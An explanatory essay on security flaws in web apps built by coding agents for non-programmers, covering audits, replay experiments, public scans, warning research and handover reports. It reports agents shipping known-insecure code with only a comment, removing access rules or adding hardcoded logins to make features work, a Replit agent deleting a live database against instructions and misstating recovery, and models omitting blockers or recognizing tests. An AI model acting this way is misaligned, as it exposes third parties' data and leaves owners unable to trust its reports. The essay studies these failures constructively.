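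Two AI auditors examined each application twice, with a different set of security instructions each time, and reported 11,150 suspected flaws. Merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI had not introduced left 2,125. Another agent then looked for a way to exploit each one, trying harmless attacks on the live site, which reduced the number to 1,287. Finally, two of the researchers reviewed these independently and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

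Of the applications sampled, 182 (91%) had flaws, and half of those had six or more. About two-thirds of the flaws were high or critical severity. Broken access control, the finding most relevant to the physiotherapist, appeared in 64% of the applications. More than three-quarters of these access flaws were in the backend, the part of the program that runs on a server and never appears in a preview.

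Another 54% of applications were open to injection, in which a program treats a visitor's input as an instruction. One of these flaws could give an attacker full control of a server. About half of the applications had faults in how they checked who was logging in.

With 200 applications, the 91% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, but the applications may not be typical. All were open-source projects with some documentation. People who publish their code probably know more about software than the physiotherapist, so her site could be worse. But agents have improved since the older projects were written, so it could also be better. Deng and colleagues found similar patterns in the Claude Code and Lovable projects when they analysed them separately.

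The audit also didn't compare the applications with ones written by human programmers, so it doesn't show that agents write less secure software than people do. But the physiotherapist's patients might otherwise have used a paper diary, which can't be read remotely.

### Eight ways the flaws got in

Two of the researchers read the code, its comments and its change history to find out how each flaw arose. They settled on eight causes, which they call failure modes. The table gives an invented example of each for the booking site.

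| Failure mode | Share of flaws | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 55.5% | The request does not mention who can open a record, and the agent adds no check |
| Demo-oriented design | 14.7% | A fixed password, "demo", opens the owner's pages |
| Incomplete change propagation | 9.3% | The agent protects the new page for the back-pain class but not the older appointment pages |
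| Function-fix side effects | 8.4% | The calendar shows an access error, and the agent removes the access rule |
| User-dependent security | 6.1% | The agent saves a backup of the patient list and expects the owner to keep it private |
| Forgotten obligations | 4.2% | The agent postpones the password check and never adds it |
| Hallucination | 1.1% | The agent calls an encryption function that does not exist, and the notes stay readable |
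| Insecure instructions | 0.8% | The owner requests one shared password for all patients |

More than half of the flaws come from breaking security rules that a professional would expect a developer to follow without being told. Examples include scrambling passwords before storing them, checking what visitors type, and enforcing access on the server instead of just hiding a button.

The 55.5% may be too high, because hidden rules leave no evidence, while some other causes do. A postponed task may leave a note in the code, for instance, and a shortcut taken for a demonstration may have a comment explaining it. If an agent took the same shortcut without a comment, the researchers could easily have classified the flaw as a hidden rule. They acknowledge a similar problem with insecure instructions, which they could count only when a project had kept the instruction.

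Leaving security steps to the user causes fewer of the flaws, but it suits non-programmers especially badly. One application exported its database into backup files that the user was supposed to leave out of the public copy of the project. The user published them, exposing people's names, e-mail addresses and scrambled passwords. Other steps left to users included setting configuration values and updating components with known weaknesses. An experienced developer does these things routinely, but if the agent doesn't mention them to the physiotherapist, nobody will do them.

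In other cases the agent had left a record of its shortcut. One log-in routine contained a note to add password verification later and "just log them in" for now. In another project, the agent got around a log-in error by adding a second way in, with the user name and password written into the code. In a third, it stored secret access tokens in the browser using a simple encoding that anyone can reverse, and described this as suitable for a demonstration. Such shortcuts, classified as demo-oriented design, function-fix side effects and forgotten obligations, account for 27% of the flaws. Better security knowledge alone would probably not have prevented them, because the agent was trying to get something working quickly.

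People who build one request at a time are particularly at risk of incomplete change propagation, where the agent makes a change in one part of the code but not everywhere it is needed. In one application, the agent added a key check to a new group of functions but left 11 older ones open. The physiotherapist could run into this every time she adds a feature. If she asks for better protection, the agent might add it only to the pages it writes that day.

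### Requesting the same feature again

Deng and colleagues then tested what would have prevented the flaws. They selected 70, leaving out hallucinations because those are hard to reproduce. For each flaw, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and had an agent build the same feature again. The baseline was a short request in a non-expert's words, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the model. Seven other set-ups each changed one thing from the baseline. The agent attempted each feature three times in each of the eight set-ups, for a total of 1,680 runs. None of the requests revealed the flaw to avoid.

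| What changed from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Harness includes security-hardening instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request tells the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
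| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The production request contains no security advice, but it worked about as well as a set of security instructions. It reduced the flaw rate for hidden security rules from 24.2% to 6.1%. The paper classifies these flaws as "knowledge defects", but the model evidently had much of the necessary knowledge, since it applied many of the rules when the request indicated that the software was for real use. The physiotherapist's request already implies real use, because patients will use her site. But the agent may not infer this, and she can't be expected to know the phrase that would make it do so. A platform could add that phrase to every such request.

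Telling the agent to review its changes made little difference. Perhaps an agent that treats its task as producing a working calendar will mostly check whether the calendar works.

Detailed technical instructions made security much worse. According to the researchers, agents followed these instructions more literally and used less of their own judgement about security. A non-programmer could easily give an agent such instructions by pasting in a professional-looking specification from the internet, or one that another chatbot wrote. An agent should not take a long specification as evidence that its author has thought about security.

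Choosing a stronger model helped only up to a point. Sol brought back the flaw in 55 of 210 runs and Terra in 54, or about 26% each. Luna, the weaker model that Replit's paying subscribers start with, did clearly worse at 39.5%, though that rate may not apply in Replit's own harness.

An 11% rate for one flaw can still mean a high risk for a whole application. Suppose the physiotherapist's site has six places where a flaw of this kind could arise, each with an 11% chance. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one flaw would be 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%. At the baseline rate, it would be about 83%. These figures are only rough illustrations, because the experiment used features that had already gone wrong once, and because one careless decision can cause several flaws. The experiment also checked only whether the original flaw returned, so a "safe" run could contain a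 different one.

The same request also gave different results in 22% of the combinations of feature and set-up, where some of the three attempts had the flaw and others didn't. A platform that tests its agent once on a booking site therefore learns little about whether the next site the agent builds will have the flaw.

### Agents that saw the risk

The flaw came back in 434 of the 1,680 runs. Deng and colleagues read the records of these runs and found that in 90 of them, about one in five, the agent had explicitly recognized the risk and still delivered the insecure code. It often wrote a warning, comment or recommendation instead of fixing the problem.

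A comment in the code might be enough for a programmer, who could read it and fix the flaw, but the physiotherapist will never open that file. Even if the agent warns her in the chat, she may not understand what to do about it. An agent that knows how to fix a security flaw in its own code should therefore fix it.

The true share may be higher than one in five, because the count includes only cases where the agent wrote the risk down, and some agents may have recognized it without doing so. It may also be lower, because an agent that wrote the risk down may not have understood how serious it was.

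### Adding a list of security requirements

A full list of requirements might help more than one phrase about production. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) tested this with six small web applications, including a blog, a shop and an administrator's dashboard. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, built each one twice, from prompts that were identical except that one ended with a general list of ten security requirements. The first requirement was to check every request and allow each user only what they are entitled to, with refusal as the default. Others were to store passwords only in scrambled form and to keep secret keys out of the code.

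Andročec examined the 12 programs with automatic scanners and by hand, and confirmed 75 problems, 51 in the versions without the list and 24 in the versions with it. All 13 of the most serious problems, 2 critical and 11 high, were in versions without the list. One of these versions, a task manager, had a secret key in its code that would have let an attacker impersonate any user.

The list reduced the number of problems in all six applications, which would happen by chance only about one time in 64 if the list had no effect. But the agent built each version only once, and Andročec alone decided which problems were real and how serious they were. The test also suited the list, because Andročec based both the applications and the requirements on the same common categories of security flaw.

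Detailed instructions did harm in the replay experiment, but Andročec's list helped, probably because it made security part of the task. Technical details about how to build a feature can distract an agent from security. The list was also the same for every application, so a harness could supply it without the physiotherapist seeing it.

Two earlier benchmarks from 2025, summarized by Andročec, also found a large gap between working and secure code. In BaxBench, models wrote 392 backends, and researchers successfully attacked about half of each model's working programs. SusVibes used 200 tasks from real software projects. A leading coding agent of the time completed 61% of them correctly, but only 10.5% both correctly and securely.

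Hints about possible vulnerabilities did little to improve the SusVibes results. Andročec's list may have worked better because it was fuller, but he also used a newer model on small new applications, while the SusVibes agents had to work inside existing projects. Both benchmarks tested models that have since been replaced, so the percentages should not be applied to current agents. The gap still existed in 2026, as the replay experiment found with the GPT-5.6 models.

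### What outsiders can read

Security firms have also scanned live sites from the outside, where they see much less than an auditor with the code. The Hamburg firm Crissy Field worked with the newspaper Handelsblatt on one such scan, and Handelsblatt published the findings in November 2026. According to KIberblick, the firm found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public archive of web pages and examined the 34,545 that stored data in Supabase.

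Of these, 24,664 sent database entries to a visitor who had not logged in. This is often harmless, since a shop wants everyone to see its prices. But on 7,403 sites the entries included e-mail addresses. Some were public contact addresses or test data, so Crissy Field does not present this as a count of confirmed leaks. The firm also found more sensitive data, including over 1,000 records with passport numbers and a forum that exposed more than 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages. It did not download whole databases, so the sites may have exposed more than it counted.

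*Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security firm UpGuard could read 16,326 Supabase databases without any credentials, and that more than half contained personal data. UpGuard's researchers blame applications built by coding agents. According to *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page by Abbi Labs, which sells a similar scanning service, UpGuard checked about 300,000 websites by requesting a table called "users" from each. Only about 5% of the sites failed, but a clinic that kept its records in a table called "patients" could have passed this test while exposing all of them.

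A third firm, Red Access, came across exposed applications while studying employees' unauthorized use of AI. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the firm found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* (2026), citing WIRED's coverage of the same research, describes more than 5,000 applications with essentially no security controls. Axios confirmed several cases itself, including a shipping company's application that listed the vessels the company expected.

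Some of those applications may have been public only because nobody changed a setting. Red Access's researchers said that some of the tools made applications public by default. Search engines had also indexed many of the applications, so people could find them by accident.

None of these scans gives a reliable rate for all AI-built software. Crissy Field's sample came from an archive that doesn't represent all Lovable applications, UpGuard's scan was not limited to AI-built sites, and all three firms sell security services. Their rates are also much lower than the audit's 64% for broken access control, partly because a scanner tests only one or two ways in, while an auditor with the code can look for all of them. The scans do show that the problem extends well beyond open-source projects, to sites that hold real people's passports and messages.

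Lovable told Handelsblatt that the problem affects the whole industry. Its documentation says that users must make sure their application meets the security requirements of its purpose, the same position it took on the 2025 register entry. Lovable does automatically run a quick scan for problems such as missing access rules when a user publishes an application. A more thorough scan runs only if the user starts it, and KIberblick notes that Lovable does not promise complete security from either scan. The physiotherapist has little reason to start the second scan if the first finds nothing.

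### What an agent should do without being asked

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a set of principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule allows it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice, because when a rule is missing, someone who should have access can't get in, and complains. In a system that allows access unless a rule forbids it, a missing rule can go unnoticed for years because everything seems to work.

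Denying access by default suits a non-programmer particularly well because she can see when the agent has forgotten to set a permission. If the agent starts with every database table closed and forgets to give the receptionist access, the receptionist will say so on the first morning. But nobody at the practice will notice if the agent starts with every table open and forgets to restrict strangers.

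Abbi Labs reports that on 30 October, Supabase stopped making new tables available through its public data interface by default. Existing tables keep their access, so the change does not protect the sites that the scans found.

Closed defaults also create a new danger, because the receptionist's complaint goes back to the agent, which can remove the error by opening the table to everyone. Flaws of this type, called function-fix side effects, came back in 13 of 27 baseline runs (48%) in the replay experiment, the highest rate of any type. The sample is small, but the result suggests that agents are least careful when something visible is broken. The harness should let an agent open access only to a named group, such as reception staff, and only to the data that group needs. Treatment notes should stay closed to the receptionist until the physiotherapist says otherwise.

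An agent should also test access the way an intruder would. For the booking site, it could create two invented patients, log in as the first and request the second patient's appointment, then try again without logging in. Both requests should fail. The agent can save these tests and run them after every change, which would catch older pages that a new protection doesn't cover. An automatic scanner is useful too, but it is a poor substitute for these tests. In Andročec's study, no scanner detected that an attacker could impersonate users of the task manager, and their most severe alert was false.

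The agent should finish the steps it would otherwise leave to the user, such as keeping backups out of public folders and replacing default passwords. Deng and colleagues recommend that the harness check that these steps are done before an application goes live. They also recommend that work stop when the agent has recognized a risk but not fixed it, rather than continue with the risk only noted in a comment. The same mechanism could find forgotten tasks by searching for notes about unfinished security work.

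### Whether a toy needs securing

One objection is that most of this effort would be wasted. Only about 11% of the applications in the study were live, and people abandon many projects within an hour. If the physiotherapist builds a game to teach her children the names of the bones, it doesn't need access rules, and a log-in page would only annoy the children. Having the agent write and test the extra security code can also take time and money.

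The objection is right about some kinds of security work, but the basic protections are probably worth having even if most applications never need them. Suppose they take an agent two extra minutes per application (an invented figure), or 200 minutes for 100 applications. If 11 go live and 64% of those would otherwise have had broken access control, the work could protect up to seven, at about 29 minutes of the agent's time for each. That seems a small amount of time to spend to avoid exposing even one clinic's patients' data.

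Adding protection later is also harder than it sounds. The project with 11 unprotected functions got its key check after those functions were written, and the agent didn't go back to add the check to them. A prototype can also become a real tool without anyone deciding that it should. The physiotherapist might start with invented patients, enter a few real ones to test the calendar, and then send the link to a colleague. She might never tell the agent that the prototype had become a medical record system.

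Even an application that really is a toy can contain something worth stealing. One of the audited projects contained a key to OpenAI's paid service, and its instructions were to disguise the key with a simple letter-shifting cipher. Anyone who decoded it could have used the service at the owner's expense. Projects under 5,000 lines had an average of about two flaws, and those over 20,000 had 12. But the small projects had more flaws per line of code, so an application's size is not a good reason to skip basic security.

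The agent can match the rest of the security work to what the application does. Every project can start with closed database tables, secret keys outside the code and a private preview, because these add almost no work for the user. The bone game can stay at that level. If the physiotherapist adds a diagnosis field, invites a second person or tries to publish, the agent should run the access tests and review the older code, even if she still calls it a prototype.

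## Reporting risks and helping the user check the result

An agent that has tested the booking site as an intruder would knows more about the site's risks than the physiotherapist does. It has to decide what to do about each risk and what to tell her, and she needs a way to check that what it says is true.

### Four responses to a known risk

The agent can fix a problem without mentioning it if no owner could want the problem and the fix changes nothing the owner would notice. For example, if the database stores passwords in readable form, the agent should scramble them and carry on. The owner has nothing to decide, and a message would only distract her from more important ones.

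If the fix changes how the practice works, the agent should make it and tell the physiotherapist what changed. For example, if patients must now confirm their e-mail address before their first booking, some older patients will ring to ask why they can't book, and the physiotherapist needs to know the reason before they call.

A warning is appropriate when only the user can remove the risk. For example, the platform's cheapest plan might keep backups for only a week, and she would have to pay to keep them longer. The warning has to include something she can do about the risk, so "your database may be vulnerable" is not enough. If the agent can fix the problem itself, it should do that rather than only warn her, but agents sometimes note a risk and deliver the flawed software anyway.

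The agent should refuse to publish when it can neither fix a problem nor confirm that the problem is gone, and a failure would seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk. For example, if one test patient's account can still open another's record after several attempted repairs, the agent should keep the site private. It should tell the user exactly what would need to happen before it would publish.

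The right response to a risk can change as the work goes on. At first, the agent should fix a missing access rule quietly, but if the fix keeps failing, the missing rule becomes a reason not to publish.

### What a client gets by not asking

Fixing problems unasked matters because clients rarely request security and human developers do not reliably provide it on their own. In *"If You Want, I Can Store the Encrypted Password"*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) hired 43 freelance developers online to write the registration code for a website, and asked only some of them to store passwords securely. In their first submissions, most of the freelancers who had not been asked stored passwords as plain text, while few of those who had been asked did. Paying €200 instead of €100 made no clear difference.

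The researchers then went back to the freelancers who had stored passwords in plain text and asked for secure storage. Some responded with Base64, a way of rewriting text that anyone can reverse. A client who knows how passwords should be stored can reject that, but the physiotherapist would have accepted it and published the site.

This study gave one task to a few dozen people, so it can't show how often professionals in general leave security out. It does suggest that hiring a person instead of an agent would not have solved her problem. The offer in the paper's title is also a poor model for an agent, because it gives the decision to the person least able to make it.

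### Which warnings people heed

When the agent cannot remove a risk, it depends on the user to read a warning and act on it. The best large-scale evidence on whether people do this comes from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) observed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed during ordinary browsing. Users followed most of the warnings about malicious software and fake sites, continuing past a tenth of Firefox's and a quarter of Chrome's.

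Users were less careful with SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot confirm that it has a private connection to the right site. Firefox users continued past a third of these warnings. Chrome users continued past 70%, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*. Both browsers were warning about the same kind of danger, so differences in how they presented it probably explain part of the gap, though their users may also have differed.

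Felt and other Google researchers then redesigned Chrome's SSL warning and published the results in 2015. They tried to follow the usual advice to make the text short, specific and free of technical terms, and people still did not understand it well. But when the layout made the safe choice the obvious one, the share of people who took it rose by nearly 30 percentage points. Google adopted the new design.

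An agent could borrow this approach by offering the physiotherapist a large button that keeps the site private until the problem is settled, and putting "publish anyway" on a second screen. She might then do the safe thing without knowing why, which is not ideal, but explaining database permissions to her would probably work less well. The design also makes false alarms more harmful, because the layout will steer her just as firmly when the agent is wrong.

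The browser figures are probably too optimistic for the physiotherapist's case. Someone who leaves a suspicious web page loses very little, but she may have spent a weekend on her site and told her patients that it opens on Monday.

People pay less attention to warnings they see often. Akhawe and Felt found that people dismissed the most common SSL errors fastest, and CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports their advice to limit how many alerts people see. If a platform shows the physiotherapist twenty notices in a week and nineteen turn out not to matter, she will learn that closing them is harmless. The agent should interrupt her only when she has to act before the work can safely continue. It can put everything else in a note she reads at the end of the day. If five pages are missing the same rule, it should report them all in one message.

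### When the report is the only evidence

A programmer who doubts an agent's report can read the code or run the tests herself, so a false report usually just wastes some of her time. The physiotherapist has to rely on the report for much of the booking site.

How much the physiotherapist can rely on the agent's message depends on the agent's honesty. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of sites like hers expose patient records when the agent finishes. If the agent always says "your patients' records are private", the risk is still 30% after she reads the message. If it says this about every safe site and half of the unsafe ones, the risk is 0.15 ÷ (0.70 + 0.15), or about 18%. If it says this about every safe site but only 5% of the unsafe ones, the risk is about 2%. She reads the same sentence in all three cases and cannot tell which kind of agent wrote it.

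Developers currently catch many of the false reports. *AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) cites research by Tang and colleagues, who found that coding agents can report a task as complete when functions are missing. Tang and colleagues looked at cases where an agent had departed from what the developer wanted and the record showed a resolution. In 91% of these, the agent corrected the problem after the developer explicitly objected, which a user who cannot see that anything is wrong will not do.

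### The deleted database

The best-known case of an agent misinforming its user happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application on Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the application's live database, even though Lemkin had told it to make no changes without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

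When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent admitted deleting the data and wrote that it had "panicked". It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. He also reported that the agent had earlier made up data and produced misleading test results. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced several changes, including separating the development database from the live one.

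The false statement about the backup was arguably the most dangerous part of the report. Lemkin had enough experience to question it, but a physiotherapist who believed it might have spent days retyping appointments, or told her patients that their records were lost. The confession was of little use, because a model can write a convincing account of panic that doesn't explain what the program did. The physiotherapist would need to know what the agent deleted, when, whether a backup exists and whether anyone has tried to restore it.

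### Obstacles the agent does not mention

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the agent cannot send test reminders because the e-mail service rejects its password. It finishes the rest of the site and writes, "Reminders are set up for the day before each appointment." The code does schedule them, but no patient will receive one.

OpenAI tests for this kind of omission, and its newest models are more prone to it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on one such test, called "Blocker Deception".

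OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can report obstacles when instructed to. An app-building company that runs the same model in its own harness would have to add such instructions itself, and its customers would have no way to check whether it had.

The models may also behave better in tests than in real use. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than its predecessor did. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he interprets an unchanged score as a decline.

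Instructions alone are probably not enough to make the agent's summary accurate. The harness keeps its own record of which commands failed and which tests ran, so it can check the summary against it. It could block the word "tested" unless the record contains a successful test of the current version. If the e-mail service rejected the password and the model left that out of its note to the physiotherapist, the harness would add it.

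### Tests in the owner's own words

The physiotherapist can do some of the checking herself if someone tells her what to try. An acceptance test checks that the delivered software behaves as a requirement says, and it need not involve any code. Even access control allows a simple one:

1. Log in as Anna, an invented patient, and open her last appointment. Copy the address at the top of the browser.
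2. Log out and paste the address back in. You should see the log-in page and nothing about Anna.
3. Log in as Ben, another invented patient, and paste it again. The site should refuse to show you the appointment.

Each step states what she should see, so she does not have to judge whether the result is reasonable. If she sees Anna's appointment at step 3, she has found a serious flaw in about two minutes.

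Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because she has checked only one page and one route to the data, and a stranger might query the database directly. The agent has to run the wider tests, and it should tell her that her test covers only part of what needs checking.

The agent should base the expected test results on what the user asked for and write them down before it builds the feature. If it writes the tests afterwards by looking at the code, it will record whatever the code already does as the correct result for a late cancellation. After a change, the agent can rerun the saved tests itself and ask the user to repeat only the checks that need her judgement, such as whether a patient would understand the message about the late fee.

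### Putting the program back into words

The agent can also describe the finished program in language the user can correct. *"What It Wants Me To Say"* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of this for spreadsheets. The user types a request, and a language model writes the code. The system then translates the code into plain steps with predictable wording. If a step is wrong, the user edits its wording and the system produces new code.

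In a study with 24 people, this helped users better understand what the system could do and how to phrase requests for it. Liu and colleagues call the method "grounded" because the description comes from the code, not from the original request. This matters for the booking site because a summary of her request would only repeat that "patients can see their past appointments", while a description of faulty code would show that "anyone who has an appointment's address can see that appointment".

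A model that has just built the site from her request may describe what it meant to build rather than what it actually built. It would be safer to have a second model that sees only the code write the description, or to fill it in from test results.

Readers often don't notice what an explanation leaves out, so a fixed form may work better than paragraphs. For data access, the form could be a table with a row for each kind of person who might try to view the data, including strangers.

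| Who | Appointment times | Treatment notes |
|---|---|---|
| The physiotherapist | All | All |
| The receptionist | All | None |
| A patient | Their own | Their own |
| Anyone on the internet | None | All |

She can see what is wrong in the last row without knowing what a database is. A paragraph about how patients log in could easily have left out strangers. But the table is only as good as the tests behind it, and a spreadsheet study with 24 people does not show that owners of whole applications would catch such errors.

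### Agents that act as customers

Nobody can try every page on every kind of phone after every change, so a platform can have other agents do it. He and colleagues built a system called AppLooper around this idea. A development agent writes the application, and three other kinds of agent check each version:

- Virtual users carry out tasks in a real browser, each in the role of a particular kind of customer, such as an office worker with a phone.
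- A testing agent reproduces failures and checks that old features still work, but cannot change the application.
- An "owner-intent" agent compares the result with what the owner has actually said or confirmed.

In one of the paper's examples, a virtual user adds an item to a to-do list and reports that the saved item shows no deadline. The development agent changes the code, and the same virtual user tries again. AppLooper records both attempts and the version each one tested, so a success on an old version cannot count as evidence for a newer one. For the booking site, one virtual user might be a parent with two children in treatment who finds that the site cannot distinguish between them.

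Simulated customers do not always find the problems that real ones would. He et al. cite an earlier system, SimUser, whose findings on a simple smartwatch screen overlapped with real users' by 36% to 100%, depending on the group and the type of problem. A virtual patient who behaves like a real one also has no reason to edit a web address, so the platform needs an agent that plays an intruder.

### More trust, but not clearly a better application

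He et al. tested AppLooper with 30 people, who rated their programming experience at 1.5 out of 5 on average. Ten of them studied or worked in computing, so not all were non-programmers. Each participant proposed an idea for an application, which AppLooper and a simpler system each built. The simpler system also used Claude Code as its development agent, the same model and an independent evaluator, but it lacked AppLooper's three extra kinds of agent. Before approving a version, participants had to try each main function and mark whether it worked.

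Twenty people preferred the AppLooper version, 3 preferred the other, and 7 had no clear preference. When deciding whether to release the applications, 16 trusted the AppLooper version more, 3 trusted the other more, and 11 had no clear view. Both results were statistically significant, but the trust result is less robust because it loses significance if the undecided answers are split evenly between the two systems.

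It is much less clear that AppLooper produced better applications. Participants rated their quality at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for the others, but none of the differences in the study's 15 ratings remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The ratings were also opinions. The closest measure to a count of faults was a question about whether the finished application had got stuck or broken. Eleven participants reported at least one such problem with AppLooper's version, and ten did with the other.

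Both systems had criteria for when a version was ready, and no final version from either system met them. Yet the owners, who had just tried out every main function, judged 29 of the 30 AppLooper versions and 28 of the others ready to release. They were not necessarily wrong, since the criteria were so strict that even a minor issue sent a version back for more work.

Participants could also see which system had the additional agents, so some of their trust may have come from knowing that more checks had taken place, whatever those checks found. Ten people said feedback from AppLooper's agents made them less inclined to try the application again themselves, compared with three for the simpler system. An owner who relies on the agents instead of checking the application herself is safer only if they catch more problems than she would have.

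Because of all this checking, AppLooper's models read about eleven times as much text on average, and the median time to reach the version for final approval was 18 hours instead of just under one. That much checking might be reasonable for a clinic's software but excessive for a game about bones.

He and colleagues also cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. An interface that linked requirements to an agent's assumptions and actions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not clearly improve their overall judgement. To test whether its reports help owners, a platform should therefore plant faults and count how many the owners find, because asking whether they feel reassured would only measure their confidence.

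### Paying someone to look

The physiotherapist's site holds health records, so she should probably pay a security professional to check it before real patients use it. The freelancer study suggests that she should ask specific questions rather than just "Is it all right?", and the agent can write them for her. She could ask whether someone without an account can read anything about a patient, whether one patient can read another's records, where the backups are, and who can open them.

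The agent can also make the review cheaper. Most of the code in a booking site concerns things the user can judge herself, such as the calendar. If the agent gives the reviewer a list of the database tables, the access rules and the tests it has run, the reviewer can spend the paid hours on the parts the user cannot check.

The physiotherapist cannot judge the reviewer's work any better than the agent's, so the credence-good problem applies to the reviewer too. A reviewer who also sells repairs has an incentive to find more to repair. She can reduce this problem by paying a fixed fee for the review alone and asking the reviewer to demonstrate each serious flaw using invented patient records. The reviewer repeats the demonstrations after the agent has made its repairs, so that the physiotherapist can see an attack succeed and then fail, even if she does not understand how it works.

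A review also covers only the version the reviewer saw. If she adds online payments the following month, the agent should tell her that the old review doesn't cover them.

### A handover note

When the agent believes it has finished, it should give her a note she can read in a few minutes. The note below is for a version of the site that works but is not ready for real patients.

> **Your booking site is working, but it is not public. Please do not enter real patients yet.**
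>
> *What is not safe yet*
>
> - Nobody has confirmed that the hosting company may store health data for your practice. You may need a written agreement with them.
> - The site makes a backup every night, but nobody has tried to restore one. You could lose bookings if something went wrong.
>
> *What you need to do*
>
> 1. Send the attached questions about health data to your professional body or a data protection adviser. The site can't go public until you have an answer.
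> 2. Do the three log-in checks on the next page, which take about five minutes. If you ever see another patient's appointment, stop and report it here.
> 3. Choose an evening for the agent to practise restoring a backup.
>
> *What the agent assumed*
>
> - Patients can cancel online until 24 hours before their appointment. After that they have to ring you.
> - Your receptionist can see appointment times but not treatment notes.
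> - Reminders go out by e-mail, so a patient without an e-mail address gets none.
>
> You confirmed that patients with a new problem, or returning after an operation, get forty minutes. You do not need to check that again.
>
> *What the agent tested in this version*
>
> - An invented patient and a visitor without an account each tried to open another patient's appointments, on every page and directly through the database. Neither succeeded.
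> - Two patients asked for the same slot at the same moment, and only one got it. The Tuesday class took eight people and refused the ninth.
> - The agent did not test older phones or what happens if the e-mail service stops working.

The note puts the unsafe items first because the user may not read to the end. It separates the agent's assumptions from the rule she confirmed. It also lists what nobody tested, because she might otherwise reasonably conclude from the successful tests that everything works.

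She may ignore the note, so publishing depends on the question about health data rather than on whether she has read the page. The agent should put technical details, such as the access rules and full test results, in a separate file for a reviewer.

### When the owner may overrule the agent

Suppose the physiotherapist reads the note and tells the agent to publish the site anyway. It is her practice and her money, and she may resent a program that refuses. Her resentment would be reasonable, because an agent that blocked every choice it considered unwise would be very hard to work with.

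The agent should avoid paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice for her own good. If the user wants to run the bone game without backups, the agent should describe the possible loss in her terms ("if this breaks, you will have to make the game again"), check once that she means it, and then do as she asks. The same goes for an ugly colour scheme or a hosting plan that is more expensive than she needs. She can take risks with her own things, including foolish ones, as long as she knows what she is risking.

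Refusing to publish Mr Novak's treatment notes is different, because the refusal protects him rather than the physiotherapist. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and not merely for that person's own good. Mill was writing about society, but the distinction applies equally to an agent on a commercial platform. The physiotherapist can accept a risk to herself, but not on behalf of patients who don't know about it.

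The law lets her make decisions that affect her patients all day, as she might reply, but her professional authority covers decisions about treatment much better than decisions about the site's security. She is trained in treating knees, not in access control. Her patients also know what she is doing when she treats them and can refuse, whereas a patient who books an appointment has no idea that the site might expose it.

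Many disagreements lie somewhere in between. If she wants the receptionist to read treatment notes, the agent should point out that this is unusually broad access and then allow it, unless the law or her professional rules forbid it. She knows what the receptionist does and is responsible for her. If she wants older patients to log in with just their surname and date of birth because they forget passwords, the agent should be more reluctant, because relatives and neighbours know those details too. It could propose e-mailing these patients a single-use login link instead, so that they have no password to remember.

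The strongest reason to let her overrule the agent even on security is that the agent may be wrong. Automatic scanners raise false alarms, and a language model can misread a rule. A mistaken refusal that she cannot challenge would leave her without a booking site and could keep her patients from getting appointments. She should therefore be able to appeal to a person who can judge the evidence, such as the security professional or someone at the platform. Clicking "I accept the risk" is not an appeal, because it adds no information about whether patients are in danger.

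The agent can often narrow the dispute. If it is about past appointments, the agent can publish a calendar where patients book a time and leave a telephone number, and keep the treatment history offline until someone settles the dispute. She then has most of what she wanted on Monday, and a stranger could find much less.

She could also take the code to another hosting company and publish it there. The agent should not withhold her code to prevent this, but it should not help her publish the project with real patients' records. Some owners will leave, and a platform that loses customers this way has a commercial reason to weaken its rules. But many people who are clearly refused and offered an easy, safe alternative will presumably take it, as most of the browser users did.

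## Measuring behaviour on underspecified requests

A platform company that wants its agent to ask useful questions and report honestly needs to test whether it does. Most tests of coding agents are little help because they start with a complete description of the task. Some newer tests, most from 2026, start with an incomplete description and usually let the agent ask for the rest.

### How such a test works

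Most of these tests follow much the same recipe, including Ambig-SWE and HiL-Bench. For the booking site, it would go like this:

1. Researchers write a complete description of the site, with automatic tests for every requirement. One requirement is that patients can cancel free of charge until 24 hours before their appointment.
2. They remove some of the requirements, including that one, from the request that the agent will receive.
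3. They give the complete description to a simulated user, who plays the owner.
4. The agent reads the shortened request, asks the simulated user questions and builds the site.
5. The researchers run the tests on the finished site and compare the agent's questions with the list of what they removed.

They usually also run the agent with the complete description, and sometimes with the short request and nobody to ask. If an agent gets the cancellation rule wrong, these extra runs help show whether it did not know the rule or could not build it.

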